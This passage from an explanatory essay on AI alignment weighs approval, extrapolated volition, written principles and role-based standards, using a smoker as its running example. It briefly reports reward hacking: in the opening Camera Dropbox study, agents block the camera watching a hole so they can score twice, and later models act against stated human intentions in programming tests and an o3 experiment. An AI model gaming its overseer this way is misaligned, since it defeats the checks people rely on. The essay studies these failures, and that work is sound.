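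*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with an overseer that is itself a trained model. In the game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. In the original researchers' data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have trained too briefly to learn either the task or the cheat.

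### Plans she can't follow

Approval becomes harder to use the more the system's abilities differ from the patient's. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this through imaginary memoirs of humans whose purpose is to serve ants. He assumes that the humans obey perfectly, so whatever goes wrong comes from the kind of guidance ants can give.

In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans understand it and steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal because no ant could grasp what it was. Many colonies collapse. In another memoir, the humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease. Both rules resemble plan preview and rule out most of what would have helped.

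Giving the humans more freedom causes different problems. When they pursue only the satisfaction of killing anteaters, they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ant colonies. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

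With today's medicine, the smoker is better placed than the ants. She can't follow the immunology behind a new drug, but she can understand that it doubles her chance of living ten more years and may take away her sense of taste. Patients routinely approve treatments this way and rely on their doctors for the rest. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will never be so far ahead of people, and suggests that many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind. For such systems, it may be enough for people to approve the consequences, as long as someone other than the system can check the description of them.

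### Fred and the diamond

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* ends with a safe genie that shares all its user's standards of judgement, so the user hardly needs to make a wish. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already tried to describe what such a machine should follow. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

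The gain is obvious when the person has made a factual mistake. Suppose the smoker orders a carton of low-tar cigarettes because she believes they are harmless, but would ask for help quitting if she knew better. Handing her the carton is like handing over box A.

Most cases are less simple, and Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as she is now;
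- spread is how unpredictable her wishes are, as when she has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow;
- muddle is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't.

A smoker who misses cigarettes whenever she quits and regrets them whenever she smokes is muddled, and more facts won't help her.

Extrapolation can also take account of who a person wants to be. In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve and claims that he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. By the same reasoning, a smoker's volition includes quitting if she wishes she had no craving, but may not if she is content with her habit.

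The danger is that a helper can justify almost anything by appealing to a wiser version of the patient who isn't there to object. Yudkowsky warned people against doing this to each other, because our forecasts are too unreliable and our urge to interfere with others for their own good is too strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision. Yudkowsky was less sure that the same rule suits a powerful machine. He thought a genie would not have helped Fred if it explained why his wish would be fatal and then granted it because he insisted.

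His full proposal was meant for a superintelligence acting for all of humanity, which would look for what people would agree on if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Strong, settled wishes would count for more than muddled ones, so a determined 10% might outweigh a half-hearted 60%. The machine would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying all cheesecakes, but not filling anyone's life with them. When the forecasts became too chaotic, the machine would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

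Under this caution, a firm prediction that a patient will regret her choice could justify delaying an irreversible operation far more easily than forcing one on her. It would not settle whether she should smoke. She might become a committed non-smoker after six months with a support group, or be content to smoke after six months with her old friends. She would be well informed in either case, and nothing about her today makes one of these future selves the true one. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and have the machine hold back, which is sensible but leaves the gap in her request unfilled.

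He also had no procedure for the extrapolation. He joked that someone could apply the same label to imagining Fred as a potted plant and interpreting the waving of his leaves.

### Contracts, constitutions and their vague words

People have long relied on shared rules to cover what they can't foresee. Courts, for example, read implied terms into contracts that leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies this idea to a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around it, because the society around a contract supplies the terms it leaves out. Gabriel draws on the same paper when he suggests that an AI may need to understand a culture's institutions and practices before it can understand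 what an instruction implies.

AI companies have begun to write some of these terms down. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to look for the goals and unstated standards behind them. It also wants them to care about people's long-term well-being and respect their right to make their own decisions. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Anthropic leans towards that person's choice. In its Model Spec, the equivalent document, OpenAI likewise asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording.

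Under such principles, the model would act towards the smoker much as a good doctor does. It would explain what smoking is doing to her, offer help with quitting, improve whatever else it can, and leave the decision to her. The principles don't need to include a list of banned plans because the language model reading them already knows how doctors behave.

A company can state a principle clearly and still train a model that breaks it. In both the programming tests with no honest solution and the experiment on o3, models acted against what they had been told people wanted. Those models are older than the current documents, so the results don't measure compliance with the present wording.

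Even a model that followed written principles perfectly would still have to interpret them, because "too literally", "well-being" and "their own decisions" are as open to interpretation as "safely". If the smoker asks the model to order her cigarettes, one principle favours ordering them and another favours talking to her first. It helps that the constitution leans towards respecting her choice if she endangers only herself, but someone still has to decide whether that is true when she has a child at home. Rules for each such case would need more vague words, as Winograd found with "Is the patient eating?"

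Unlike approval and extrapolation, written principles can protect people who never took part in the conversation, such as the child. Anyone can also read them, argue about them and ask for changes, which nobody can do with an extrapolated wish inside a machine.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Most of these proposals aim to get a person's preferences right, even when they disagree about which ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that aim.

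Part of their case is that systems which learn preferences get people's preferences wrong. Many such systems describe people with a formula like the one the lava-avoiding robot applied to its designer, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Suppose the smoker lights up nine times out of ten when she has the chance. With β at 1, the formula implies that smoking is worth about 2.2 units more to her than not smoking, since the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. But an addict who gets nothing out of smoking could show the same pattern. The formula can't account for this because it allows only for random mistakes, and an addict's mistakes are systematic.

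A deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, and some of those values have no common measure. The smoker may care about living to see her grandchildren and about the half-hour on the balcony with her sister, without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other. Scoring both with a single utility number imposes a rate anyway. Her preferences also change with time and company, so "satisfy her preferences" doesn't specify which ones. And the standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't distinguish decent ones from cruel ones.

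Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet the standards of their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would. A medical system would follow the standards of good medical care, so it would raise the subject of smoking with a patient but wouldn't hide her lighter. A coach she had hired to make her quit might well hide it. Her preferences and the cigarettes are the same in both cases, but the roles permit different actions.

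Defenders of preferences have several replies. A richer model can include addiction, changing tastes and a wish not to crave cigarettes, and the system can stay uncertain about all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend better models of human choice, including ones that leave some options unranked. Judging an assistant by the standards of its role also still involves preferences, because a good assistant pays close attention to what its user wants. And the standards of a role can be bad. Doctors once thought it proper to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and many patients who wanted the truth would have done better with a system that followed their preferences.

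It is also unclear how the negotiation would work. Smokers, doctors, insurers and tobacco companies would all have a claim to take part, and some would want "good medical care" defined to suit them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review with brief arguments, and don't claim to have settled any one point. Their strongest case is against using preferences alone. A role can limit what the system may do to the smoker while her preferences guide how it helps her. Gabriel's combination of personal direction and moral constraints has much the same structure.
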